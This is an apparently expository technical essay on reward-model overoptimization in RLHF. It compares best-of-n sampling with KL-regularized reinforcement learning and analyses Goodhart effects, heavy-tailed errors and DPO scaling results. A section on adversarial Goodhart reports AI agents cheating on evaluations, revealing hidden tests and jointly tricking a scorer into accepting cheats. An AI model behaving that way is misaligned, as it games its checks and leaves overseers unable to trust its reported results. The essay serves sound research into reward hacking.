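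Ordinary policy gradients follow a different path. With one adjustable number per answer, the gradient for an answer is its above-average reward multiplied by its current probability, so good but rare answers get small updates. In the earlier example, the base policy gives three outputs 75%, 20% and 5% of the time, and they score 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The top output beats the average score by nine times as much as the middle one does, but the first update raises its number only 2.3 times as much. For the same small gain in expected reward, this update uses about 1.7 times as much KL as the ideal trainer. Real networks are more complicated, but the path is inefficient even in this calculation, which has no sampling noise or irrelevant phrasing.

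Gao and colleagues attribute the higher KL of trained policies to their many small updates, each of which builds on the last. They found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps therefore roughly quadruples the KL, whereas doubling $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling adds less than 0.7 nats.

This explains why reinforcement learning moves so far from the initial policy, but not why it gains less reward per nat of KL. The ideal trainer's KL also grows with the square of time when scores follow a bell curve, yet none of that KL is wasted. The waste must come from errors within the steps. PPO estimates each update from a finite batch, and errors in that estimate remain in the policy that generates the next batch. In best-of-n, an unlucky set of samples affects only one answer.

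Trained policies also use more KL than necessary because all prompts share one set of weights, whereas the tilt adjusts every prompt separately. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) notes that the formula for the tilt assumes that some setting of the network's weights can produce it. Suppose the proxy favors bulleted lists on half of the prompts and is indifferent on the rest, and training raises the share of answers with lists from 50% to 90% on all of them. This adds 0.37 nats of KL on every prompt. A policy that added lists only where the proxy favors them would get the same gain with half the average KL.

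Nobody has measured how much of PPO's extra KL comes from each of these causes. The causes also overlap, because a habit learned on one prompt is often an irrelevant change on another.

### Equal scores, different answers

Changes that don't affect the proxy score may still matter to a reader. Suppose half of the base policy's answers at some proxy score are correct, with a gold reward of 1, and half are confidently wrong, with a gold reward of −1. Best-of-n and the tilt both keep that mix at this score, but training might change it. If confident answers scored well on other prompts, the update could make confident wording more common here too.

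If training raises the share of wrong answers at this score from 50% to 80%, it uses 0.19 nats of KL, as much as best-of-2. The proxy reward stays the same, but the average gold reward at this score falls from 0 to −0.6. Training could instead raise the share of correct answers to 80%, which would use the same KL and raise the average gold reward to 0.6. KL that doesn't increase the proxy reward can therefore be harmless, harmful or useful, and neither the KL nor the proxy reward distinguishes these cases.

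### Choosing a horizontal axis

Plotted against KL, reinforcement learning improves more slowly than best-of-n and also overoptimizes more slowly. The slower decline may not mean that reinforcement learning is more robust, because if many of the nats go into irrelevant changes, the policy has been optimized less than its KL suggests. OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law summarizes this problem as "not all nats are equal." Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. It still works well within one method, and their fitted curves depend on it.

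Training steps would be no better as a common unit. Best-of-n has no training steps, and even within PPO, the 6-billion-parameter policy moved less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one in the same number of steps.

Estimated KL can also miss obvious changes in a policy's output. Gui and colleagues trained dialogue and summarization models with methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, including direct preference optimization (DPO). These models drifted much further from the base policy's style than models trained with Gui and colleagues' own method at similar win rates, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The estimated KL did not reflect these differences in length. Gui and colleagues point out that KL between language models is hard to estimate from a limited sample, and that training against the estimate can exploit its errors. The KL value used for best-of-n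 comes from a formula, so it has no such sampling error.

The methods can also be compared by proxy reward, which both optimize. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods' curves were much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. However, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward early on, so it needed a higher proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n. Later, it peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

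Neither difference has a settled explanation. If both methods only reweighted answers by their proxy score, and produced the same scores on every prompt, their gold rewards would be equal. But the plot compares the methods only at the same average score. Two policies with the same average can spread their scores differently or make their gains on different prompts, and PPO may also have changed the mix of answers at each score. Comparing PPO's answers with base-policy answers that have the same proxy score on the same prompt would isolate the last possibility.

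Reward scales differ between models, so proxy reward is suitable for comparing methods only when they optimize the same proxy. A developer choosing between the methods can more directly compare the quality of their answers when each stops at its own best point. By that standard, reinforcement learning did better in Gao and colleagues' setup, but best-of-64 did better in WebGPT, though it could also consult more web pages.

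### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which ought to reduce wasted KL, raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with penalties of different strengths.

For gold reward, the penalty therefore acted like early stopping. A run with a stronger penalty settled at a smaller divergence from the base policy, with about the same gold reward as an unpenalized run at that divergence. The extra proxy reward did not bring extra quality, which is a reason not to treat KL efficiency on the proxy as a goal in itself.

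The comparison again depends on the choice of axis. When gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, the penalized runs look worse in the range where gold reward is still rising, because they reach each proxy score at a smaller KL, where gold reward is lower.

Gao and colleagues had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Even in the runs without a penalty, PPO's limit on each update indirectly slowed the drift from the base policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, but gives no measurements. Gao and colleagues' one comparison in a single setup doesn't settle the question.

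Some penalties may also fail because their implementation estimates the gradient incorrectly. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) tests this by training a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 70 billion, using only the KL divergence between them as the loss. A simple token-by-token estimate of the gradient steadily reduced the divergence. A variance-reduced version, which looks like an improvement but has the wrong gradient, made little progress. The choice of estimate made little difference when the two policies were close, as they usually are under a strong penalty. Under a weak penalty, the policy can drift much further, and a faulty gradient could then leave it well short of the tilt.

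### Changing the optimizer and changing the target

If the optimizer causes the extra KL, a different algorithm with the same target might do better. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) replaces PPO with an algorithm that learns a value for each possible next token, and varies the KL penalty on a summarization task and a dialogue task. The new algorithm's curves of reward against KL were very similar to PPO's, and the differences seemed to be mostly noise. Both algorithms may have been near the optimum, or both may have fallen short of it by a similar amount.

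*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports a clear improvement over standard methods on three datasets. Its method, DAR, keeps the policy near a blend of the base policy and the current policy. However, the plots measure DAR's KL against the same blend, so some of the apparent reduction in KL may come from how it is measured.

More informative experiments train a model to imitate best-of-n. Like a PPO policy, this model writes one answer per prompt, but its target is the best-of-n distribution. If it matched best-of-n, PPO's different target would probably explain its poor results. If it still fell short, the training itself would also be partly responsible.

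Amini and colleagues ran the cleanest of these tests. They kept PPO as the optimizer but trained the policy to minimize its KL divergence from the best-of-n policy. In practice, they reward an answer for the logarithm of its proxy quantile, estimated from a few hundred base-policy answers to each prompt. Because $n$ is a setting in the objective, raising it requires no further draws.

They tested this variational best-of-n (vBoN) on a small GPT-2 model that continues movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier's probability of "positive" as the reward. They varied the strength of each method and counted the models on the *Pareto front*, meaning those that no other trained model beat on both reward and KL:

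| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

(BoNBoN is Gui and colleagues' method for imitating best-of-n.) Actual best-of-n remained ahead of all four.

PPO's poor result on win rate may be due to its target, since best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate and the tilt for the raw reward is not. But the target can't explain PPO's result on average reward, in the last column. No target is better than the raw-reward tilt on that measure, so no vBoN model could have beaten PPO if PPO had reached its own optimum. The optimizer must have fallen short, and it came closer to its optimum when given quantiles. Amini and colleagues suggest this is because quantiles are insensitive to outliers and to the scale of the reward, which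 often causes trouble for reinforcement learning. However, they ran PPO with a library's default settings, and counting the models on the front does not show how large the differences were.

Taking the best of two answers, each itself the best of two, is the same as taking the best of four. Ten rounds of this doubling give best-of-1,024, at 5.9 nats from the base policy, so in theory a method can reach it in small steps without using extra KL. Sessa and colleagues tested small steps with a T5 model that summarizes news articles. One version imitated best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of the base policy directly. The other repeatedly imitated best-of-2 or best-of-4 of an *anchor*, a copy of the policy refreshed every 1,000 training steps. Both versions had essentially the same trade-off between proxy quantile and KL.

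How the anchor is updated affects the KL. Sessa and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 7B once with an anchor that they replaced every 50 steps and once with an anchor that moved 2% of the way toward the current policy at every step. Reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL stayed significantly lower with the smoothly moving anchor. Both runs had the same target, best-of-2 sampling from the anchor, so the lower KL came from smoother training.

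The smooth version also earned more reward per nat than REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, at all four penalty weights tested, from 0.001 to 1. REINFORCE was optimizing the raw reward under a KL penalty, so its shortfall must again come from the algorithm rather than the target. The imitating model's KL rose linearly during training, as it should under repeated best-of-2, where each round after the first few adds about 0.69 nats.

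Gui and colleagues held the target fixed and changed the loss. They drew eight answers per prompt from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a separate reward model, which served as the ground truth, picked the best and the worst. They then trained on these answers in three ways. With unlimited data, the best-of-8 policy would minimize all three losses:

- Fine-tuning on the winners alone barely improved on the base policy.
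- A loss on pairs compared how much more likely the model made the winner than the loser. To match best-of-8, the logarithm of that ratio has to rise by 18.15 on average. But a model can achieve this while making both answers *less* likely, as long as the loser drops further, and the lost probability tended to go to very long responses.
- BoNBoN combines the two losses, and came much closer to best-of-8 in both win rate and length.

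Three losses with the same ideal solution thus gave three quite different policies. The ranking of the imitation methods is less certain, because each team found its own method best. BoNBoN did very well in Gui and colleagues' experiments, but it produced only a few of the points on the front in Amini and colleagues' sentiment test.

Most of these experiments score the trained model with the same reward that guided its training, so they explain the missing proxy reward but not the fall in true quality. Amini and colleagues came closer to measuring true quality in a summarization test, where they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against one reward model and judged its summaries with a larger, separate one. With $N = 100$, actual best-of-n scored highest. vBoN clearly beat PPO at the lower sampling temperatures, 0.25 and 0.5, and roughly tied with it at 0.75 and 1. But they tested only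 one value of $N$ and one matching penalty for PPO, so the results don't show whether a model trained to imitate best-of-n would also decline like best-of-n under stronger optimization.

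## Why true quality stops rising and falls

Best-of-n and the tilted distribution change only how often each proxy score comes up. Their effect on true quality therefore depends on how good the base policy's answers are at each level of the proxy ranking. Under strong optimization, only the top of that ranking matters.

### Both curves average the same function

Let $g(u)$ be the mean gold reward of the base policy's answers at proxy quantile $u$. Weighting $g$ as each method does, with $r(u)$ as the proxy score at quantile $u$, gives the expected gold rewards

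$$G_n = \int_0^1 g(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_\beta = \frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{r(u)/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{r(u)/\beta}\,du}.$$

Both sets of weights shift toward $u = 1$ as optimization gets stronger. If $g$ rises throughout, both curves do too. If $g$ rises to one peak and then falls, a standard theorem about weights of this form implies that each curve has at most one peak. In the limit, both curves approach the mean gold reward at the very top of the proxy ranking, which may be far below the base policy's average.

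The slope of the tilt's curve has a simple form. Differentiating $G_\beta$ with respect to $1/\beta$ gives

$$\frac{dG_\beta}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(\text{gold},\, r),$$

the covariance of gold and proxy reward among the answers that the *optimized* policy gives. (For best-of-n, replace $r$ by $\log u$.) At the start this is the covariance under the base policy, which is roughly what a test set of ordinary answers measures. The peak comes when the two rewards are no longer correlated among the policy's current answers. A test on ordinary answers can thus predict how fast quality rises at first, but it contains little information about where quality peaks.

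Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use closely related identities to study how optimization makes a model agree with users' false beliefs. They show that best-of-n changes the average of any bounded trait by $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait},\, u^{n-1})$, where the covariance is under the base policy. They also point out that the change can reverse direction as optimization gets stronger. A trait that lowers the proxy reward on average becomes rarer under gentle optimization, but it can become common under strong optimization if a few of the answers that have it score extremely high.

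### A proxy that is wrong only at the top

Suppose gold reward equals $u$ everywhere except in the top 1% of proxy scores, where it is 0. The proxy ranks 99% of the answers perfectly, and the rest exploit some flaw in it. Best-of-n then gives

$$G_n = \int_0^{0.99} u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}.$$

The first factor is the ordinary gain from picking a higher-ranked answer. The second factor shrinks as flawed answers appear more often among the draws. The table compares best-of-n with two tilts at the same KL divergence, one using the quantile as its reward and the other using a raw score that follows a bell curve.

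| $n$ | KL (nats) | Best-of-n | Tilt on the quantile | Tilt on a bell-curve score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

With best-of-n sampling, true quality is highest at 9 and 10 draws, which tie exactly, and is lower than the base policy's from 69 draws on. The average proxy quantile rises throughout, from 0.50 to 0.999.

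With the tilt on the raw score, true quality peaks earlier and lower than with best-of-n, at about 0.67 after 0.7 nats. The tilt puts more weight on extreme scores, so at 1.40 nats it gives a flawed answer 26% of the time, compared with 10% for best-of-10. Later, quality declines more slowly than with best-of-n because the tilt's scores stay spread out, and at 5.91 nats 13% of its answers still score below the flawed region.

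In this example, true quality under ideal KL-regularized RL starts to fall at about half the KL divergence that it does under best-of-n. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it started to fall at a much higher KL divergence under PPO than under best-of-n. A different $g$ would give different numbers, but the contrast suggests that true quality peaked late under PPO more because some of the KL divergence didn't change the proxy score than because PPO is especially robust.

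The proxy in this example would also pass almost any ordinary test. It ranks two random answers from the base policy correctly 98% of the time, because it errs only when one of them falls in the top 1%. Gao and colleagues guessed that proxies with equal test loss withstand optimization equally well. That can hold only for proxies whose mistakes are distributed in similar ways, because a proxy much less accurate than this one can be safe to optimize.

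### Noise alone does not make quality fall

Take a proxy score equal to the gold reward $X$ plus an error $Z$ that is independent of it, and let both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues give the average gold reward at a proxy score $s$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true quality. If gold and noise have equal variance, half of any increase in proxy score is an increase in true quality and the rest is noise. The formula is linear in $s$ with a positive slope, so gold reward never stops rising as the proxy score increases. The formula also holds approximately when $Z$ is a small bounded error with any distribution.

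With equal variances, the proxy ranks only 75% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-1,000 sampling against it still raises gold reward by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 for a perfect proxy. Developers who looked only at accuracy would prefer the 98% proxy from the previous example, even though best-of-1,000 sampling against that proxy destroys nearly all the existing quality.

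Gao and colleagues call the loss from independent noise *regressional* Goodhart, a name from a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. This loss leaves true quality lower than the proxy score but doesn't make it fall. Since Gao and colleagues did observe falls, they conclude that either the noise in their proxies violates these assumptions or something else causes the falls.

*Causal* Goodhart is related to the regressional kind and occurs when the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality without causing it. For example, answer length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that learned to reward length would then favor longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their curves, but it may affect the two methods differently. Best-of-n selects from answers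 the base policy wrote, so if the policy's long answers tend to be informative, the selected ones also tend to be. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to write longer answers that are no more informative, which breaks the correlation between length and quality.

### Failure outside the training range

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimization moves the answers outside the range covered by the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons. The reward model would then score longer answers higher without limit, even beyond the length at which they stop being better. In other experiments with the InstructGPT prompts, they had seen optimized policies produce very long answers even where a short one was preferable.

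The same failure also occurs when the proxy leaves out something that matters. In a 2020 paper cited by Gao and colleagues, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that under certain conditions, optimizing such a proxy causes unlimited loss of true utility, whatever the optimization method. Their toy environments produced curves much like those measured in language models.

Best-of-n goes less far outside the training range than reinforcement learning does. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the proxies trained on 90,000 pairs of answers written by the policy. About 180 of those 180,000 answers would fall in the top thousandth for their prompts, and about three in the top sixty-thousandth, so the training data contain few answers like the winners at large $n$. PPO's answers may have no counterpart at all in the training data, and $g(u)$, an average over base-policy answers, may not describe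 them.

### Do the fitted coefficients separate noise from failure?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the two coefficients in their fitted formulas, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-n and $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ for reinforcement learning, correspond to the two kinds of Goodhart effect. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with $d$, and they interpret the gap between its slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They interpret $\beta$ as mostly extremal Goodhart.

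A small model shows when this reading works. Let the proxy scores $s$ on a prompt follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the mean gold reward at score $s$ be $as - bs^2$, a parabola that turns down at high scores. The tilt moves the bell curve's center to $\sqrt2\,d$ without changing its width, so the gain in gold reward is exactly

$$\sqrt2\,a\,d - 2b\,d^2.$$

This is the best-of-n formula with $\alpha = \sqrt2\,a$ and $\beta = 2b$. Actual best-of-n sampling gives a similar curve in this model, though not an exact parabola. The coefficient $a$ is the correlation between proxy and gold on ordinary answers when gold reward is scaled to unit variance. Noise lowers this correlation, as it must for the reading to hold. The coefficient $b$ measures how badly the proxy fails at high scores.

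The same calculation also casts doubt on the reading for reinforcement learning, because it predicts a parabola for the *ideal* RL policy, while PPO's measured curves fit a formula with a logarithm. If the proxies' mistakes alone determined both curves, the two methods would have nearly the same formula, at least with bell-shaped scores. The logarithm must come partly from how PPO uses its KL, so a $\beta$ fitted to PPO reflects the optimizer as well as the reward model.

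The RL coefficients don't separate cleanly even mathematically. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats multiplies every $d$ by about 1.2. In the best-of-n formula, this rescales $\alpha$ and $\beta$ independently. In the RL formula, it adds a constant to $\log d$, which shifts part of $\beta$ into $\alpha$. With the made-up coefficients used earlier, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ rises from 2.4 to 2.58. The RL $\alpha$ is the gold reward at a KL of one nat, which is not a boundary between noise and failure.

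The data also cast doubt on the noise explanation. If larger proxies are less noisy, $\alpha$ should rise with proxy size under both methods. It changed smoothly with size for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning a single value fitted every size. The gap between the proxy and gold slopes is hard to interpret even for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores after the experiments to fit the gold model's preferences, and a good rescaling shrinks a noisy proxy's scores, which should already close much of the gap that noise creates. They also never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so the proxy slope is uncertain.

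The distinction between noise and failure at high scores is sound. The coefficients reflect it reasonably well for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning they are better treated as a convenient way to fit the data.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The bell-curve assumption does a lot of work in the argument about noise. Kwa and colleagues examine what happens without it. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the error, and call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are more common than any exponential decay would allow:

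$$e^{tx}\,P(X > x) \to \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0.$$

If the proxy reward has such a tail under the base policy, some policies reach any proxy reward one likes at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction is short. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, changing nothing else. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of the answers now score above $t$. The KL cost is roughly

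$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

With an exponential or lighter tail, the logarithm grows at least as fast as $t$, and the cost never vanishes. With a heavy tail it grows more slowly than $t$, so a higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper. Here are the numbers for $c = 10$ and a reward whose chance of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-3}$:

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, base policy | Chance, new policy | KL (nats) |
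|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every row, or 17 standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. If the reward were normally distributed, a gain that large would require a KL divergence of nearly 150 nats from the base policy.

True utility $V$ hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. If $V$ is light-tailed, its average must approach the base policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of enormous proxy reward and no gain in utility *catastrophic Goodhart*. This part of their argument holds even if the error depends on utility.

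The theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues concede that with an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and KL would more likely both grow, and that utility might grow too. They worry more about setups that hold KL at a fixed target. Once a policy gets most of its reward from rare, extremely high-scoring answers, making its ordinary answers somewhat worse reduces proxy reward only slightly and leaves more KL for making the extreme answers more extreme.

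One experiment tested a version of this with PPO. A reward model's score stood in for true utility, and the proxy was that score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Training held the KL to a target of 0.5 and did not clip the rewards. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it filled its answers with them, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment shows that PPO can find this failure when someone builds it into the reward. According to the paper, clipping would have prevented it.

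### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens looked close to a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

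Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above average, and Llama's probability of generating it was around $e^{-1340}$. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy, but its average reward would rise by only 0.026. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the opposite, a large increase in reward with a small KL divergence.

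This evidence is limited because the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and because a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error but does not prove it. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially for their experiments. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n data also suggest light tails, because heavy tails would bend the plot of proxy reward against $d$ upward, and the plot bends slightly downward.

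### What best-of-n's cap changes

In the second row of the table above, an event becomes a billion times as likely. Best-of-n cannot do this unless $n$ is at least a billion, because it multiplies an answer's probability by at most $n$. Zhang and colleagues use this cap to bound the proxy reward. For tails that fall off like $e^{-x^\theta}$, where a $\theta$ below 1 means a heavy tail, they show that the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. With $\theta = \tfrac12$, the average reward rises from 2 for a single draw to 58 for best-of-1,000 and 136 for best-of-60,000. This growth is fast, but it is limited at any given $n$. The bound doesn't cover power-law tails like the one in the table, for which the reward grows like a power of $n$ but is still finite for each $n$.

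The protection depends on using best-of-n for every answer. Zhang and colleagues analyze a selector that takes the maximum of $n$ draws with probability $c/\log n$ and otherwise picks one at random. As $n$ grows, a measure related to KL divergence stays bounded for this selector, but with heavy tails its average reward still goes to infinity.

They conclude that best-of-n does not suffer severe catastrophic Goodhart in their setting. This holds for the proxy reward, which cannot become extremely large while the KL divergence is small. But true quality could still be poor, because when n is large enough, the selected sample's high score may come entirely from error.

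### Why independent error leads back to the base level

Kwa and colleagues prove a second result, about selecting answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They assume that the error is independent of utility, that the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stronger sense, and that utility's tail is sufficiently lighter. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the selected answers may rise at first, but it eventually returns to the base policy's average.

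This happens because a heavy tail is nearly flat far out. Suppose an answer is selected only if its utility plus error is at least 10. An answer of utility 1 then needs an error of at least 9, and an answer of utility 0 needs an error of at least 10. If the error is bell-shaped with standard deviation 1, the better answer is about 15,000 times as likely to be selected. If the error has the power-law tail $x^{-3}$, the better answer is only 37% more likely to be selected, and at a threshold of 100 the advantage shrinks to 3%. Selection at a very high threshold therefore barely depends on utility, and the selected answers have ordinary utility and very large errors.

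If the proxy's errors are independent of true quality, selecting for higher proxy scores cannot lower average quality below the base policy's. A better answer can pass a given score threshold with a smaller error, so whatever the error distribution, it is at least as likely to pass as a worse answer. The answers above any threshold therefore have an average true quality at least as high as the base policy's. Best-of-n and the tilt both give more weight to answers with higher scores, which is equivalent to mixing such thresholds, so the same bound holds for them. If either method in its ideal form leaves true quality lower than it started, the proxy's errors must depend on quality, as they do in the example where the top 1% is bad.

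Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with independent utility and error for $n$ up to 65,536. In nearly every case, the standard deviation of utility was twice that of the error. With bell-shaped error, the selected sample's utility rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t error, it peaked in all six cases, five at $n$ of roughly 100 to 1,000 and one at around 100,000. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, best-of-n never noticeably improved utility.

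If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the tilt's average utility grows without bound as the KL penalty goes to zero. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though their reward models were probably light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors depend on utility, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the answer worse. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open reward models, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open ones too.

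When the size of a proxy's error depends on utility, average utility can fall as the proxy score rises, even if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero at every level of utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a standard bell curve. The proxy is exactly right about answers with utility above 1 or below −1, and adds bell-shaped noise with standard deviation 2 to all the others. Answers with a proxy score of 1.5 then have an average utility of about 0.89, but those with a score of 3 average only about 0.45, because most of them are mediocre answers with large positive noise. As the score increases further, average utility approaches 1 without passing it. (Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but the difference doesn't affect their conclusion that utility stops growing.) Larger noise among mediocre answers than among excellent ones is therefore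 enough to cause a decline, even without heavy tails or bias.

### When the policy manipulates the scorer

The last kind in the taxonomy is *adversarial* Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues left it out because the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, but newer models can. The evaluation organization METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and Sol's cheating included exploits that revealed a task's hidden tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI agents had worked together for days to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

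Best-of-n can return only the kinds of cheating that the base policy already produces. If 1% of attempts cheat and every cheat outscores every honest attempt, as in the worked example, best-of-100 returns a cheat 63% of the time. A policy trained on a reward that favors cheating can learn to cheat more often and in ways that the base policy never tried. Curves fitted to GPT-3-era policies cannot show how quickly true quality would fall in that case.

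## Whether later experiments reproduce the curves

Gao and colleagues measured their curves on GPT-3 models with InstructGPT prompts. A footnote mentions that results looked similar in the WebGPT setting, but gives no numbers. A full replication would optimize the same proxy with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, score the answers with a separate gold reward, and continue past the point where that score peaks. Later studies mostly do only part of this, either using one method alone or replacing the other with an idealized version.

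### The same hump without a reward model

An early follow-up tested trained policies that have no separate reward model at all. DPO starts from the earlier formula for the reward in terms of the optimal policy, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$ plus a constant, with $\beta$ as the penalty weight. It puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on people's choices. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

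$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The policy acts as its own reward model. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons and, unlike a policy trained with PPO, generates no new answers during training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset.

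With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Under weak penalties, most runs peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter policy drifted furthest and started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size barely affected where the decline began, but that proxy size mattered a lot. The two results are compatible because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger proxy.

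The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but that is a weak comparison. If quality starts out rising in proportion to $d$, its slope against KL is infinite at the origin, which no quadratic in KL can match. A quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-n formula apart from a constant, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall in $d$ but don't distinguish between the two formulas.

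Two other results fit the earlier account of why quality falls. Penalizing length changed the curve, but quality still declined, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a policy's implicit reward ranked pairs of answers had little or no relation to the policy's win rate.

### Best-of-n with newer models

Best-of-n takes little compute to test, so papers that propose a new kind of reward model often include a best-of-n curve. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary Bradley–Terry proxies on 40,000 comparisons, starting from two of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. They ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts with $n$ up to 405, a KL divergence of about 5 nats, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. With the newer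 Gemma model, the ordinary proxy's own score rose the most of the three proxies they compared, but the responses it selected had the lowest gold scores.

In *APLOT* (2025), which introduced another method for training reward models, gold reward instead rose steadily over the whole range of KL tested, for answers from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The test used 300 prompts unlike the training data and a gold model with 27 billion parameters. A best-of-n curve therefore need not turn down at practical values of $n$. In both papers, though, the proxy that performed best was the one the paper introduced.

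Both papers also report PPO training, but their results can't be used to compare the two methods. Duan and colleagues ran PPO against a different, 8-billion-parameter reward model and judged the trained policies by benchmark accuracy and head-to-head preferences. They report no curve of gold reward against KL.

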